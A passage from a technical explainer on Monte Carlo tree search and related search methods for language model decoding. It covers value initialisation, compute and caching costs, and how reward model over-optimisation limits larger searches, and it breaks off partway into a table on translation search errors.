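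Adding 20 to every value in the example shows what goes wrong. The root is now worth 20.3, A 20.2 and B 20.6. With unvisited branches at zero, the prior again sends the first simulation to A, and A's estimate jumps from 0 to 20.2. In the second simulation A scores 20.6 and B scores 0.42. If the nodes under A keep scoring around 20.2, B has to wait about 4,500 simulations for its first visit. The same thing happens at each node further down, so the tree grows into a single line that follows the policy's most probable token at every step. That line is the text that greedy decoding would have produced. (Large negative values would cause the opposite problem: every untried branch would look better than every tried one, and the program would try them all before looking deeper.)

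PPO-MCTS instead starts each branch's estimate at its parent's value. Starting at 20.3, the search makes the same four choices as in the table, because adding the same number to every $Q$ leaves the order of the scores unchanged. The parent's value is also a sensible guess, since the value of a text is the average value of the texts the policy might produce next. In the original example that average is $0.6\times0.2+0.3\times0.6+0.1\times0.1=0.31$, close to the root's 0.3.

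Liu and colleagues tested the change on their sentiment task with 50 simulations per token. They measured diversity as the share of distinct word pairs in the output.

| Starting estimate | $c$ | Reached target sentiment | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's value | 8 | 86.7% | 0.79 |
| Zero | 8 | 78.8% | 0.36 |
| Zero | 16 | 79.7% | 0.62 |
| Zero | 32 | 74.0% | 0.77 |

Raising $c$ restores the diversity because a larger bonus can offset large values, but it also makes differences between values affect the search less. In this test the collapse was only partial. A search with one simulation and one branch always picks the policy's most probable token, so it amounts to greedy decoding, and it scored 64.1% with a diversity of 0.04. The search that started at zero did clearly better than that, although Liu and colleagues describe a full collapse into greedy decoding in their early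 experiments.

### Committing to a choice or starting again

TS-LLM includes three versions of MCTS, which differ in when they back up values and whether they can return to an earlier choice. The version Feng and colleagues simply call MCTS starts every search at the prompt and backs up values only from finished texts. The first answer is therefore the same as if the program had taken the highest-valued sentence at each step, and only later answers benefit from the search's earlier results.

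MCTS-α follows AlphaZero. It backs up the value model's prediction from every new node, whether or not the text there is finished. After a few simulations it commits to the most visited branch, makes that node the new root and searches again. Feng and colleagues ran 5 simulations per step on GSM8K, Game24 and PrOntoQA, and 10 on the preference task and chess endgames, where the trees are much deeper. MCTS-α can't undo a step, so with a budget of four simulations it would commit to B in the example and never return to A, whatever it later found under B.

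MCTS-Rollout also backs up from every new node, but it starts each simulation at the prompt and never commits to a branch. It adds nodes until it has found the required number of complete answers or reached a limit (51,200 generated tokens per problem on GSM8K and Game24). Despite its name, it doesn't sample rollouts to the end of the text. In the example, A now scores 0.87 and B scores 0.77, so a fifth simulation would go to A, the token that MCTS-α had abandoned.

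MCTS-Rollout generates more tokens because it can go back to earlier steps. On GSM8K, it averaged 3,400 tokens per problem, compared with 561 for MCTS-α, and was slightly less accurate. It did better than MCTS-α on Game24, where a wrong first step often makes the puzzle impossible to solve and the ability to go back should matter more.

A search that always takes the most visited branch tends to give similar answers when run again on the same tree. To vary MCTS-α's answers, Feng and colleagues sampled from the visit counts and added random noise to the priors at the root, with a weight of 25%. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) describes the same technique in AlphaZero's training, where it makes the practice games more diverse. In the example, noise of 0.1 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.8 for C would raise C's prior from 0.1 to 0.275, and the second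 simulation would visit C instead of B.

### What the visit counts approximate

AlphaZero's designers developed their version of PUCT by hand. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, later showed that it approximately solves a problem much like the one in RLHF. At a node with $K$ branches, the shares of visits approach the probabilities $y$ that maximize

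$$\sum_a y(a)\,Q(s,a)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,y\big),\qquad \lambda=c\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{K+\sum_b N(s,b)}$$

The first term is the expected value, and the second is a charge for moving away from the policy. For given estimates $Q$, PUCT always picks the branch where an additional visit raises this quantity fastest. The exact solution is

$$y(a)=\frac{\lambda\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\alpha-Q(s,a)}$$

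where $\alpha$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

After the four simulations in the example, $\lambda$ is 0.32 and the exact solution gives 34% to A, 59% to B and 7% to C. Grill and colleagues count one extra visit for each branch to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the actual shares of visits 29%, 57% and 14%. A has the largest shortfall relative to its target, and PUCT picks it next. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes the exact solution as the set of probabilities at which all the branches have the same score, which is 0.76 here.

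Developers choose the strength of the KL penalty in RLHF, but in a search it depends on the number of simulations, because $\lambda$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. After 100 simulations in the example, $\lambda$ would be about 0.10, and if the estimates stayed the same, B's share in the exact solution would rise from 59% to 84%. A longer search therefore relies less on the language model's probabilities and more on the value estimates, so errors in those estimates affect it more.

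The two penalties also take the KL divergence in opposite directions. RLHF uses $\mathrm{KL}(y\,\|\,\pi)$, which becomes large when $y$ puts a lot of probability on something very unlikely under the policy. The search uses $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,y)$, which becomes large when $y$ removes nearly all the probability from something likely under the policy. Suppose a token has a prior of 0.001 and its estimated value is 0.5 above that of all the others. With a penalty of strength 0.1, the RLHF formula would give the token a probability of 13% and the search's formula would give it 80%, so the search's penalty offers much less protection if the estimate is wrong.

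But the search must first visit such a token. If all the estimates are equal, PUCT tries a branch with prior $p$ only after about $1/p$ simulations, or about 1,000 for this token. With 50 simulations or fewer, the prior largely determines which tokens the program tries. This would explain why flattening the priors helped PPO-MCTS so much. Liu and colleagues applied a temperature of 2 to the priors, which would change the example's 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. With 10 simulations per token, this raised the share of continuations with the target sentiment from 62.6% to 79.0%. The text also became somewhat less fluent, as expected when the search tries less probable words.

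The visit counts only roughly approximate the exact solution when there are few simulations. With five visits, each branch's share must be a multiple of one fifth, and a good branch discovered in the last simulation has only one visit. Grill and colleagues compared the counts with the exact solution in MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, on the video game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions. The exact solution did much better with 5 simulations per move, and the two performed similarly from about 24 simulations. Most of the gain at 5 simulations came from training the policy on the exact solution instead of the visit counts.

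Searches over text often use even fewer simulations per option. At the first step of a Game24 puzzle, MCTS-α runs 5 simulations with up to 20 candidate sentences, so at least 15 of the 20 may go unvisited. PPO-MCTS runs as many simulations as it has branches, some of which go to deeper nodes. Both methods still choose by visit count, although computing the exact solution from estimates they already have would take little computation. Later search methods that use Gumbel sampling and Sequential Halving were designed for budgets this small.

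## Tokens, sentences and the cost of a search

A small number of simulations can reach further ahead when each move adds more text. From a new root, ten simulations can reach at most ten moves ahead, which may not finish the current sentence if each move is a token but may reach the end of the answer if each move is a sentence. The size of a move also affects how many options the search can consider and how often it must call the value model.

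### What counts as one move

When a search branches on tokens, the options at each step are known exactly, so the program can keep the 50 most probable next tokens and identify the ones it left out. The drawback is that the tree becomes very deep. A tree with 50 branches at each node and a depth of 64 tokens has $50^{64}$ paths, or about $10^{109}$, and a search can visit only a few hundred of its nodes.

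A tree built from sentences is much smaller. With six sentences at each node and eight steps, it has at most $6^8$ paths, or about 1.7 million. But the tree contains only the sentences sampled from the policy. If the policy would write the right next step 5% of the time, six samples would include it with a probability of 26%, 20 samples with 64%, and 50 samples with 92%. In TS-LLM, a node's sentences stay fixed after sampling, so searching the same tree again can't find a step that the first sampling missed. Feng and colleagues also tried building a new tree for each search, which gives more variety but multiplies the computation by the number of searches.

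They chose the unit and the size of the tree separately for each task:

| Task | One move | Maximum width | Maximum depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game24 | Sentence | 20 | 4 |
| GSM8K | Sentence | 6 | 8 |
| PrOntoQA | Sentence | 6 | 15 |
| Chess endgames | Sentence (one chess move) | 5 | 50 |
| Preference task (RLHF) | Token | 50 | 64 |

A "sentence" here is usually one line of a solution. The tree depth for GSM8K covers about 99% of the solutions the policy wrote for the training problems, and a Game24 solution always has four lines. Replies in the preference task have no obvious steps, so Feng and colleagues used tokens as steps there and set the depth to a default value.

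A program can also cut the text into blocks of fixed length. This suits reasoning models, whose answers can contain hundreds of line breaks, many of them in the middle of a thought. Wang, Zhou and colleagues allowed answers of up to 16,384 tokens, so with their preferred block of 4,096 tokens, the value model scores an answer at most four times. They tried block sizes from 16 to 16,384 tokens on the 2024 AIME, using a beam search that keeps the better of two continuations. The 4,096-token block did best at all three search budgets, and accuracy fell with smaller blocks. They suspect that the errors of an imperfect value model build up when it is used very often.

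### How wide a sentence tree has to be

Feng and colleagues tested the effect of width on Game24. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved, with the average number of tokens generated per puzzle in brackets.

| Tree width | Highest value at each step | MCTS-α | MCTS-Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 sentences | 43.2 (206) | 41.6 (243) | 43.8 (401) |
| 20 sentences | 64.8 (370) | 63.3 (412) | 71.3 (670) |
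| 50 sentences | 74.6 (528) | 74.5 (573) | 80.7 (833) |

Widening the tree from 6 to 50 sentences helped far more than switching search methods. At width 6, the three methods were about equally accurate, probably because many of the trees contained no solution.

Feng and colleagues also measured how much the sampling leaves out. They drew ten solutions per puzzle using only sentences already in the tree, and chose among them by a vote that used the outcome reward model's scores. This solved 38.8% of the puzzles at width 6 and 48.3% at widths 20 and 50. When the policy wrote ten solutions freely, the same vote solved 52.9%. The tree of width 6 therefore lost about 14 percentage points before the search made any choices. At width 50, the remaining gap is within the variation between runs.

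Width mattered much less on the other tasks. On GSM8K, going from 6 to 10 sentences left MCTS-α at about 52% but raised its token count from 561 to 824. MCTS-Rollout fell slightly, from 47.8% to 45.9%, because it more often reached its token limit without an answer. On PrOntoQA, MCTS-α already reached 99.4% with 6 sentences. On Game24, by contrast, the policy seldom finds the right steps by itself, and greedy decoding solves only 12.7% of the puzzles. A wide tree is most useful when good steps are rare but the value function can distinguish them from bad ones.

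### Counting the model calls

Plain decoding runs the policy once for each token. In PPO-MCTS, each simulation adds one node, which takes one pass through the policy and one through the value model. With $S$ simulations per token, the cost is therefore

$$S\ \text{policy passes}+S\ \text{value passes}=2S\ \text{passes}$$

where plain decoding needs one. This is the estimate that Liu and colleagues give, and it assumes that the two models are the same size. It comes to 100 passes per token at the 50 simulations of their sentiment task. A smaller value model would help, but it could save at most half, because the $S$ policy passes would remain.

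Reusing part of the tree saves more computation. When the program commits to a token, the nodes below that token are still valid, so the next search can start with them. If $S$ visits are spread over $k$ branches, the most visited branch gets at least $S/k$ of them, rounded up. When $S$ and $k$ are both 50, this guarantees only one reusable node, but Liu and colleagues report that the number is usually much higher. In the worked example in the previous section, three of the four simulations went through the chosen token. If three quarters of the nodes carried over every time and counted toward the next 50, each token would need about 25 passes instead of 100.

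A search can take far fewer forward passes than the simple estimate. On TS-LLM's preference task, MCTS-α ran 10 simulations per token but averaged 186 forward passes per reply, about 3 times the 58 for greedy decoding. The simple estimate would be 10 times as many for the policy alone. Reuse of the tree is a likely reason for the difference.

### What token counts leave out

For searches over sentences, Feng and colleagues counted generated tokens and measured running time on a machine with eight Nvidia A800 GPUs. The table gives seconds per problem, with tokens in brackets.

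| Method | GSM8K | Game24 | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.17 (98) | 0.15 (76) | 0.15 (77) |
| Ten samples with ORM vote | 0.37 (1,000) | 0.29 (800) | 0.44 (800) |
| Highest value at each step | 0.29 (485) | 0.26 (369) | 0.26 (126) |
| MCTS-α | 0.41 (561) | 0.45 (412) | 0.47 (190) |
| MCTS-Rollout | 2.27 (3,400) | 0.64 (670) | 0.48 (210) |

These are total running times divided by the number of problems, so they measure throughput, and a single user could wait considerably longer for an answer. MCTS-α took about two and a half to three times as long as greedy decoding. It also took longer than drawing ten samples on all three tasks, although it generated between a quarter and just over half as many tokens. On PrOntoQA, MCTS-α took more than four times as long per counted token as drawing ten samples did.

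Value calls explain part of this, because they take time but add nothing to the count of generated tokens. Suppose the program samples six sentences of 25 tokens each after a text of 200 tokens. The policy generates 150 tokens, but a separate value model that processes the full text for each candidate processes $6\times225=1{,}350$ tokens. Processing existing text is faster per token than generating new text, because the model can handle all the tokens in parallel.

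The token counts also seem to omit sentences that the program generated and then dropped as duplicates. A Game24 solution has about 19 tokens per line, so sampling 50 first lines should take about 950 tokens, yet the count for a whole search at width 50 was as low as 528. If duplicates are omitted, the counts understate tree search's token use most on tasks like PrOntoQA, where the policy often generates the same sentence again.

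Counting arithmetic operations can also mislead. Wang, Zhou and colleagues calculate that their value model adds only 0.024% to the arithmetic of a policy of the same size. They count only one token per value call, but a separate value model has to read all 4,096 tokens of the block first. By their formula, reading a full answer once would take as much arithmetic as writing it, so the overhead would be about 100% for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy and 11% for the 14-billion one. The added time should be much smaller, again because reading is fast. The search also saves some computation because its answers averaged 11,219 tokens, 12% fewer than the unguided policy's.

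### One network for policy and value

For Game24, Feng and colleagues also trained a single network as both policy and value function, as in AlphaZero, with the value loss weighted at half. The program could then reuse the policy's results to compute values.

TS-LLM evaluates all of a node's candidate continuations together. For 50 candidate tokens, this took 2.02 seconds with a separate value network and 0.074 seconds with a shared one. For 20 candidate sentences, it took 1.03 and 0.122 seconds. Generating the candidates took 0.067 seconds for tokens and 0.165 seconds for sentences, so evaluation took most of the time with the separate network. But the separate network also ran without a cache of earlier results, which would have made it faster, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the speedup came from sharing.

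MCTS-α was about as accurate with the shared network as with the separate ones, solving 64.1% of the puzzles compared with 63.3%. But the shared network broke the puzzle's rules more often, usually by writing more than the four permitted steps. Greedy answers grew from 76 to 166 tokens on average, and the token count for MCTS-α rose from 412 to 561. The extra text offsets some of the time saved, but probably not much.

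### Caching and batching

TS-LLM's value network lacks key-value (KV) caching, a standard part of language model software. To compute a new token, each attention layer of a transformer uses two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token. (These "values" are unrelated to the value function.) KV caching stores these numbers so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. In principle it suits trees well, because all the branches below a node share the text above it. If 20 branches of 50 tokens each follow a text of 1,000 tokens, separate caches would hold 21,000 tokens in total, while a shared one would hold 2,000. Liu and colleagues point out that caching speeds up plain decoding just as much, so it leaves their 2S ratio unchanged.

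The cache takes a lot of memory, however. In tests for *ReasonAlloc* (2026), a method of limiting its size, a 24 GB graphics card could run an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on four 8,000-token texts at once, but on only two 16,000-token texts. Those texts had no branches. A tree search that can go back also has to keep the cache for branches it has left, or rebuild it when it returns. The cache can be moved to the computer's main memory, but Feng and colleagues note that the transfers are slow.

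Batching, or generating several texts in the same pass, is the other main way to save time. A GPU that generates text spends most of its time loading data from memory, including all of the model's weights for every new token. With batching, each load of the weights can be used for many texts, which is why ten samples took only two to three times as long as one greedy answer in TS-LLM's tests. MCTS benefits less because each simulation depends on the results of the one before. TS-LLM batches the continuations of a single node but not work on different nodes. A program could run the trees for several problems side by side, but their caches would then have to share memory.

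In *ETS*, Hooper, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured how these constraints affect tree search on SGLang, a current inference engine that automatically shares the cache between texts with the same beginning. They ran a 34-billion-parameter policy and a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, on separate Nvidia H100 GPUs. They compared several searches that extend up to 256 partial solutions in parallel. REBASE, which gives more continuations to higher-scoring partial solutions but still extends some weaker ones, took substantially longer than beam search, although both generated about as many tokens and made about as many model calls.

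The difference came from the cache. REBASE's partial solutions are more varied, so they share less text and the GPU has to load more data at each step. If the cache doesn't fit in memory, the engine has to split the batch and load the weights again for each part. It may also delete the cache for earlier steps and recompute it later. Variety helps find correct answers, so a program can't simply favor branches that share text. ETS groups partial solutions by meaning and drops redundant ones, such as one of two first steps that define average speed in different words. Compared with REBASE, it reduced the cache by a factor of 1.8 and raised throughput by a factor of 1.4, with about the same accuracy on competition mathematics.

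For searches that return to earlier branches, *ArborKV* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deletes much of the cache for inactive branches but keeps their text. If the search returns to such a branch, the model rebuilds the cache from the text in a single pass. How much of the cache is kept depends on the search's score for the branch and the branch's distance from the current one. This cut peak memory use by up to about a factor of 4 with little loss of accuracy, and allowed searches that would otherwise have run out of memory.

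Some of the early timings are therefore out of date. TS-LLM's times came from a prototype that repeated a lot of computation, and an engine that shares caches should avoid much of the 2 seconds the prototype needed to evaluate a node's continuations. But even on a faster engine, each simulation still depends on the one before. Hooper and colleagues consider MCTS less efficient for this reason, so they concentrated on parallel searches, and Chen and colleagues worked on searches without a trained value function. Neither set of measurements shows how long the 2S passes of a token-level search would take on a current engine.

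## Why a larger search can give worse results

Faster engines make larger searches practical, but a larger search can return worse answers than a smaller one. One possible cause is that the program runs the extra simulations on the wrong branches. The other is error in the value model, because a larger search finds more texts that the model scores too highly. A better rule for choosing branches can fix the first problem without retraining, but it can't correct the value model's errors.

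### Simulations in the wrong places

Feng and colleagues tested only small searches, with 5 to 15 simulations. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) repeated this setup with larger searches, again using LLaMA2-7B. It compared AlphaZero-style MCTS with the paper's own version, ReSCALE, which uses the same policy and value network but chooses branches differently. The table shows percent accuracy averaged over several search settings, with the accuracy of the best single setting in brackets.

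| Budget | GSM8K, AlphaZero-style | GSM8K, ReSCALE | Game24, AlphaZero-style | Game24, ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 56.0 (58.8) | 55.1 (58.6) | 74.4 (86.7) | 71.6 (81.2) |
| Medium | 56.7 (58.3) | 57.9 (60.2) | 84.3 (86.2) | 83.4 (85.9) |
| Large | 53.6 (55.0) | 58.4 (59.7) | 82.9 (84.8) | 85.3 (85.9) |

On GSM8K, the AlphaZero-style search scored 3.1 points lower with the large budget (16,000 to 18,000 tokens) than with the medium one (6,000 to 8,000), a drop well beyond the spread of about 1 point between settings. That put it level with sampling 32 answers and keeping the one with the highest value, which scored 53.4% with 3,500 tokens. On Game24, the large budget was only 4,000 to 6,000 tokens and the drop was 1.4 points, so the evidence of a decline is weaker there. Both searches still did far better on Game24 than the best of 32 samples, which scored 54.1%.

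Ugadiarov and colleagues examined the search trees behind the wrong answers and found that most simulations had gone to a few branches. The imbalance grew with the simulation budget. Because the program chooses the most visited branch, it can pass over a better branch that has few visits. This explains why extra simulations are wasted, but less clearly why they make results worse. The value network may be part of the cause, since searching deeper below one branch also brings in more of the network's errors there.

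### Gumbel sampling and Sequential Halving

ReSCALE replaces PUCT at the root. It first gives each branch the score $g(a)+\log p(a)$, where $p(a)$ is the policy's probability and $g(a)$ is a random number from the Gumbel distribution. Keeping the $M$ branches with the highest scores is equivalent to sampling $M$ branches from the policy without replacement, which *When Diffusion Breaks Constraints* (2025) also does. With the earlier example's priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a sample of two branches includes C 29% of the time, and C is then guaranteed some simulations. PUCT gave C none of the four simulations in that example.

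Sequential Halving then divides the simulations equally among the chosen branches, drops the worse half, and repeats. Ugadiarov and colleagues give an example with 8 branches and 24 simulations. Getting from 8 branches to 1 takes three rounds, so each round has 8 simulations.

| Round | Branches left | Simulations for each | Total for each so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
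| 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

The two finalists end up with 7 simulations each, and the other six branches share the remaining 10. Since the finalists have equal numbers of visits, visit counts can't decide between them. The program ranks the branches after each round by

$$g(a)+\log p(a)+\big(50+N_{\max}\big)\,v(a)$$

where $v(a)$ is the branch's mean value and $N_{\max}$ is the number of visits to the most visited branch. After the last round the multiplier is 57, so a lead of 0.05 in value counts as much as a prior 17 times as large. ReSCALE therefore relies heavily on the value network, yet its average accuracy didn't fall at the large budget. This suggests that the network's errors alone didn't cause the decline in the AlphaZero-style search.

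*When Diffusion Breaks Constraints* describes the goal of Sequential Halving as low simple regret, which depends only on the quality of the final choice. PUCT descends from rules designed for low cumulative regret, which depends on every trial. Simple regret suits text generation better because simulating a bad branch wastes only computation.

The method also works with larger budgets. In a chemical engineering application, *Deep reinforcement learning uncovers processes for separating azeotropic mixtures without prior knowledge* (2023) starts with 16 branches and gives each remaining branch 3, 6, 12 and then 28 simulations in successive rounds, for a total of 200. It also rescales the values using the lowest and highest found in the tree so far. A value model from PPO would probably need this too, because estimates in the tens would otherwise outweigh the policy's probabilities.

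Below the root, ReSCALE uses a similar score to compute a target share of visits for each branch, then picks a branch that has received less than its target share. The estimate for an unvisited branch combines the network's prediction with the average value of the visited branches from the same node. If the prediction is 0.9 and four visits to the other branches average 0.5, the estimate is $(0.9+4\times0.5)/5=0.58$.

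Ugadiarov and colleagues tested which of ReSCALE's changes mattered most on GSM8K, using 50 simulations and up to 24 branches per node. The full method scored 60.1 ± 0.9%. Replacing Sequential Halving with PUCT at the root lowered accuracy by 4.7%, and removing the Gumbel noise lowered it by 1.7%.

These experiments cover only one model, from 2023, and two fairly easy tasks. The budget levels also change the tree's width, depth and number of simulations together, so they don't isolate the effect of more simulations. The averages don't show how well a well-tuned search can perform, since the best result on Game24 came from an AlphaZero-style search at the small budget. ReSCALE gained only modestly from extra computation, by an average of half a point on GSM8K for more than twice the tokens. It seems better at preventing a decline than at turning a larger budget into more correct answers.

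### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose a search compares texts that all have a true value of 0.5, and the value model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The search picks the text with the highest estimate, which averages 0.56 with 2 texts, 0.65 with 10, 0.75 with 100 and 0.82 with 1,000. The chosen text's true value is still 0.5, so the apparent improvement is entirely error.

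If the texts also differ in quality, some of the improvement is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the expected true value $X$ of a text with estimate $\hat{x}$. When quality and error are independent and normally distributed, and the error $Z$ averages zero, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid\hat{x}]=\mathbb{E}[X]+\big(\hat{x}-\mathbb{E}[X]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

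If quality also has a standard deviation of 0.1, half of the apparent gain is real. The highest-scoring of 100 texts then has an average estimate of 0.85 and an average true value of 0.68. The estimate is much too high, but the search still helps, and a larger search would help more.

A larger search gives worse results only if the value model's errors are worse among the texts it scores highest. Suppose the model is exact except on one text in 1,000, which is worthless but gets the maximum score of 1. A search over 10 texts has about a 1% chance of finding such a text. The chance rises to 10% with 100 texts and 63% with 1,000, and the search picks the worthless text whenever it finds one. Real value models may well have errors of this kind, because a large search reaches texts that are rare in the training data.

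### How much search a reward model can withstand

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimization as the range in which a higher score from the reward model goes with a lower true reward. Gao and colleagues made the best-known early measurement of it. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized answers against the smaller models, either with PPO or by picking the best of up to 60,000 samples, and scored the results with the gold model.

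The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},\qquad \mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and its training data, and KL measures how far the selected answers have moved from the policy's usual ones. They fitted this curve with samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000. The score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where KL is four times as large. Because KL grows so slowly with $n$, this can take a lot of sampling. If the gold score peaked at 32 samples, for instance, it would return to its starting level at about 60,000.

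Larger reward models and more training data gave higher gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy didn't make over-optimization worse. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL for a 6-billion-parameter policy as for one with 1.2 billion. Adding a KL penalty to PPO had about the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. They didn't test tree search, and their gold standard was itself a model.

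Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derived a limit on how much best-of-N sampling can lose to such errors. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error on the policy's answers. Let $C$ be the coverage coefficient, which is large when the policy rarely writes the answers that a better policy would give. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the true reward falls short of the better policy's by at most

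$$\frac{C}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

With more samples, the first term shrinks because the policy is more likely to write a good answer, and the second grows because the reward model is more likely to pick an overrated one. In the example with one overrated text in 1,000, $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.001, so the second term is 0.1 for 10 samples, 0.32 for 100 and 1 for 1,000, which is the whole range of the reward. This is an upper limit, but Huang and colleagues also constructed cases where the loss grows in proportion to $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

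Their remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, draws $N$ answers and chooses among them at random with the weights

$$w(y)=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\hat{r}(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the reward model's score, $\beta$ sets how cautious the method is, and $\lambda$ makes the average weight equal to 1. The weight rises linearly with the score, whereas the KL-penalized distribution that RLHF aims for uses an exponential. Suppose 999 answers score 0.5 and a single bad one scores 1. Best-of-1,000 always returns the bad answer. With $\beta=0.1$, sampling with exponential weights returns it 13% of the time and sampling with linear weights 0.6%, although the same $\beta$ doesn't represent exactly the same caution in both formulas. For any fixed $\beta$, the method's guaranteed performance doesn't get worse as $N$ grows.

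Huang and colleagues tested best-of-N and InferenceTimePessimism with 8,192 answers per question from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. With the smallest of their four reward models, best-of-N lowered GSM8K accuracy by 5.6% relative to the policy, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the largest, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism by 12.4%. A good reward model can evidently still improve accuracy on school mathematics when the search is very large. Many of the differences between the two methods weren't statistically significant, even though the comparison used the best $\beta$ for InferenceTimePessimism.

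### When a search discards every good path

These results are for finished answers. A search that discards unfinished texts can also lose a correct solution before the policy completes it. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, studied this in beam search over solution steps with two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath. The policy generated 8 continuations for each partial solution, and a value model or a process reward model selected which ones to keep. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct final solution.

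On GSM8K, search with a process reward model had coverage more than 20 points higher than sampling with one solution each, but about 5 points lower with 32 each. On MATH, search with a value model fell behind sampling at 4 solutions and was about 20 points behind at 32. Coverage favors independent samples because the solutions left in a beam often share steps and therefore mistakes. The search's coverage mostly still rose as it kept more solutions, but more slowly than with sampling. When Yu and colleagues kept 8 solutions and increased only the number of candidates at each step, however, coverage stopped improving and sometimes fell.

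To find the cause, they completed each candidate up to 16 times and checked whether any completion was correct. In 77% to 89% of the failed value-guided searches, the value model had at some step discarded every candidate that could still lead to a correct answer. In the rest, the policy had not generated such a candidate. The problem was worse on harder questions, where search should be most useful because correct solutions are rare. With 32 solutions, value-guided search was 3 points behind repeated sampling on the easiest level of MATH and 24 points behind on the hardest. The gap on the hardest level grew to 33 points when the training data left that level out.

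Yu and colleagues tried choosing candidates at random, giving higher probabilities to those the value model scored higher. At their highest temperature, 10, the choice was almost uniform. If scores run from 0 to 1, the best candidate is at most 11% more likely to be chosen than the worst. This kept a usable candidate more often than choosing by the value model's ranking did, by 6 percentage points on MATH and by 11 on the hardest level when that level was absent from training. The highest-ranked candidates may resemble one another, so that one mistake eliminates every usable candidate, while a random choice keeps a mixture.

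Another remedy was to complete each candidate once and have the value model score the finished solution. This helped less on MATH, by 1.7 points, and requires much more computation. The paper measured these gains at individual selection steps, so it isn't clear how many more problems either remedy would solve. A larger value model or more training data might also reduce the errors, but the paper didn't test this.

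### Going back when the values disagree

Small errors can also add up over a long text. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a policy writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and the text must contain no *c*. The value model is exact except that it overrates every text ending in *a*. If the error is 10%, weighting each letter's probability by its value produces an *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. A text of 10,000 letters then contains about 240 extra *a*'s, nearly five standard deviations too many. Every text still meets the requirement, so the error distorts the mix of texts without lowering the reward.

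In another of their examples, the reward does drop. The policy generates zeros and ones, the reward is the share of ones, and the value model's predictions lag one token behind. The predictions can't help choose the next token, so half the tokens are ones, compared with 73% in the target distribution. But each prediction shows whether the previous token was a good choice, and a program that can backtrack could use this.

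VGB moves at random between texts in the tree. From an unfinished text, the chance of adding a particular token is proportional to the policy's probability for the token times the value of the longer text. The chance of deleting the last token is proportional to the value of the current text. Half the time, VGB stays where it is, which the proof requires. With exact values, going forward and going back are equally likely, because a text's value is the average value of its continuations. If the learned value function gives a text a value of 0.6 but its continuations average only 0.2, three out of four moves from that text go back.

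Rohatgi and colleagues proved that this prevents errors from building up with length. Their main theorem assumes that the program has access to the true reward of a finished text and that every prediction is within a fixed factor of the true value. The distribution of finished texts then comes as close as desired to the target distribution after a number of steps roughly proportional to $H^2$, where $H$ is the number of moves in a full text. Ignoring constants and repeated runs, that is 64 steps for a solution of eight sentences and 90,000 for an answer of 300 tokens. If the predictions are accurate only on average, the guarantee is weaker and the bound on steps grows with $H^5$.

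The experiments with VGB were small. A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote test cases for a Python function, and VGB matched the target distribution of lengths better than sampling without backtracking (an error of 70 versus 92). The two methods were about equal on the types of objects in the tests and on the number of distinct tests. VGB needed more computation in most of the experiments. TS-LLM's MCTS-Rollout can also return to earlier steps, but the theorem doesn't apply to it because it follows the highest PUCT score instead of moving at random with these probabilities.

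## Comparison with beam search and repeated sampling

Beam search and repeated sampling (generating several complete answers and picking one) are simpler ways to use extra computation than MCTS. Either can use a trained scorer, so comparing MCTS with versions that lack one would attribute the scorer's gains to the tree search.

### Why more probable text can be worse

Ordinary beam search looks for the most probable text, but in machine translation it works partly because it fails to find that text. To measure this, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built an exact search, which is guaranteed to find the most probable translation. Because every added token lowers a text's probability, the search can discard any partial translation that is already less probable than a complete one it has found. They translated 2,169 sentences from English to German and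 measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for the overlap in word sequences with a human translation.

| Search | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
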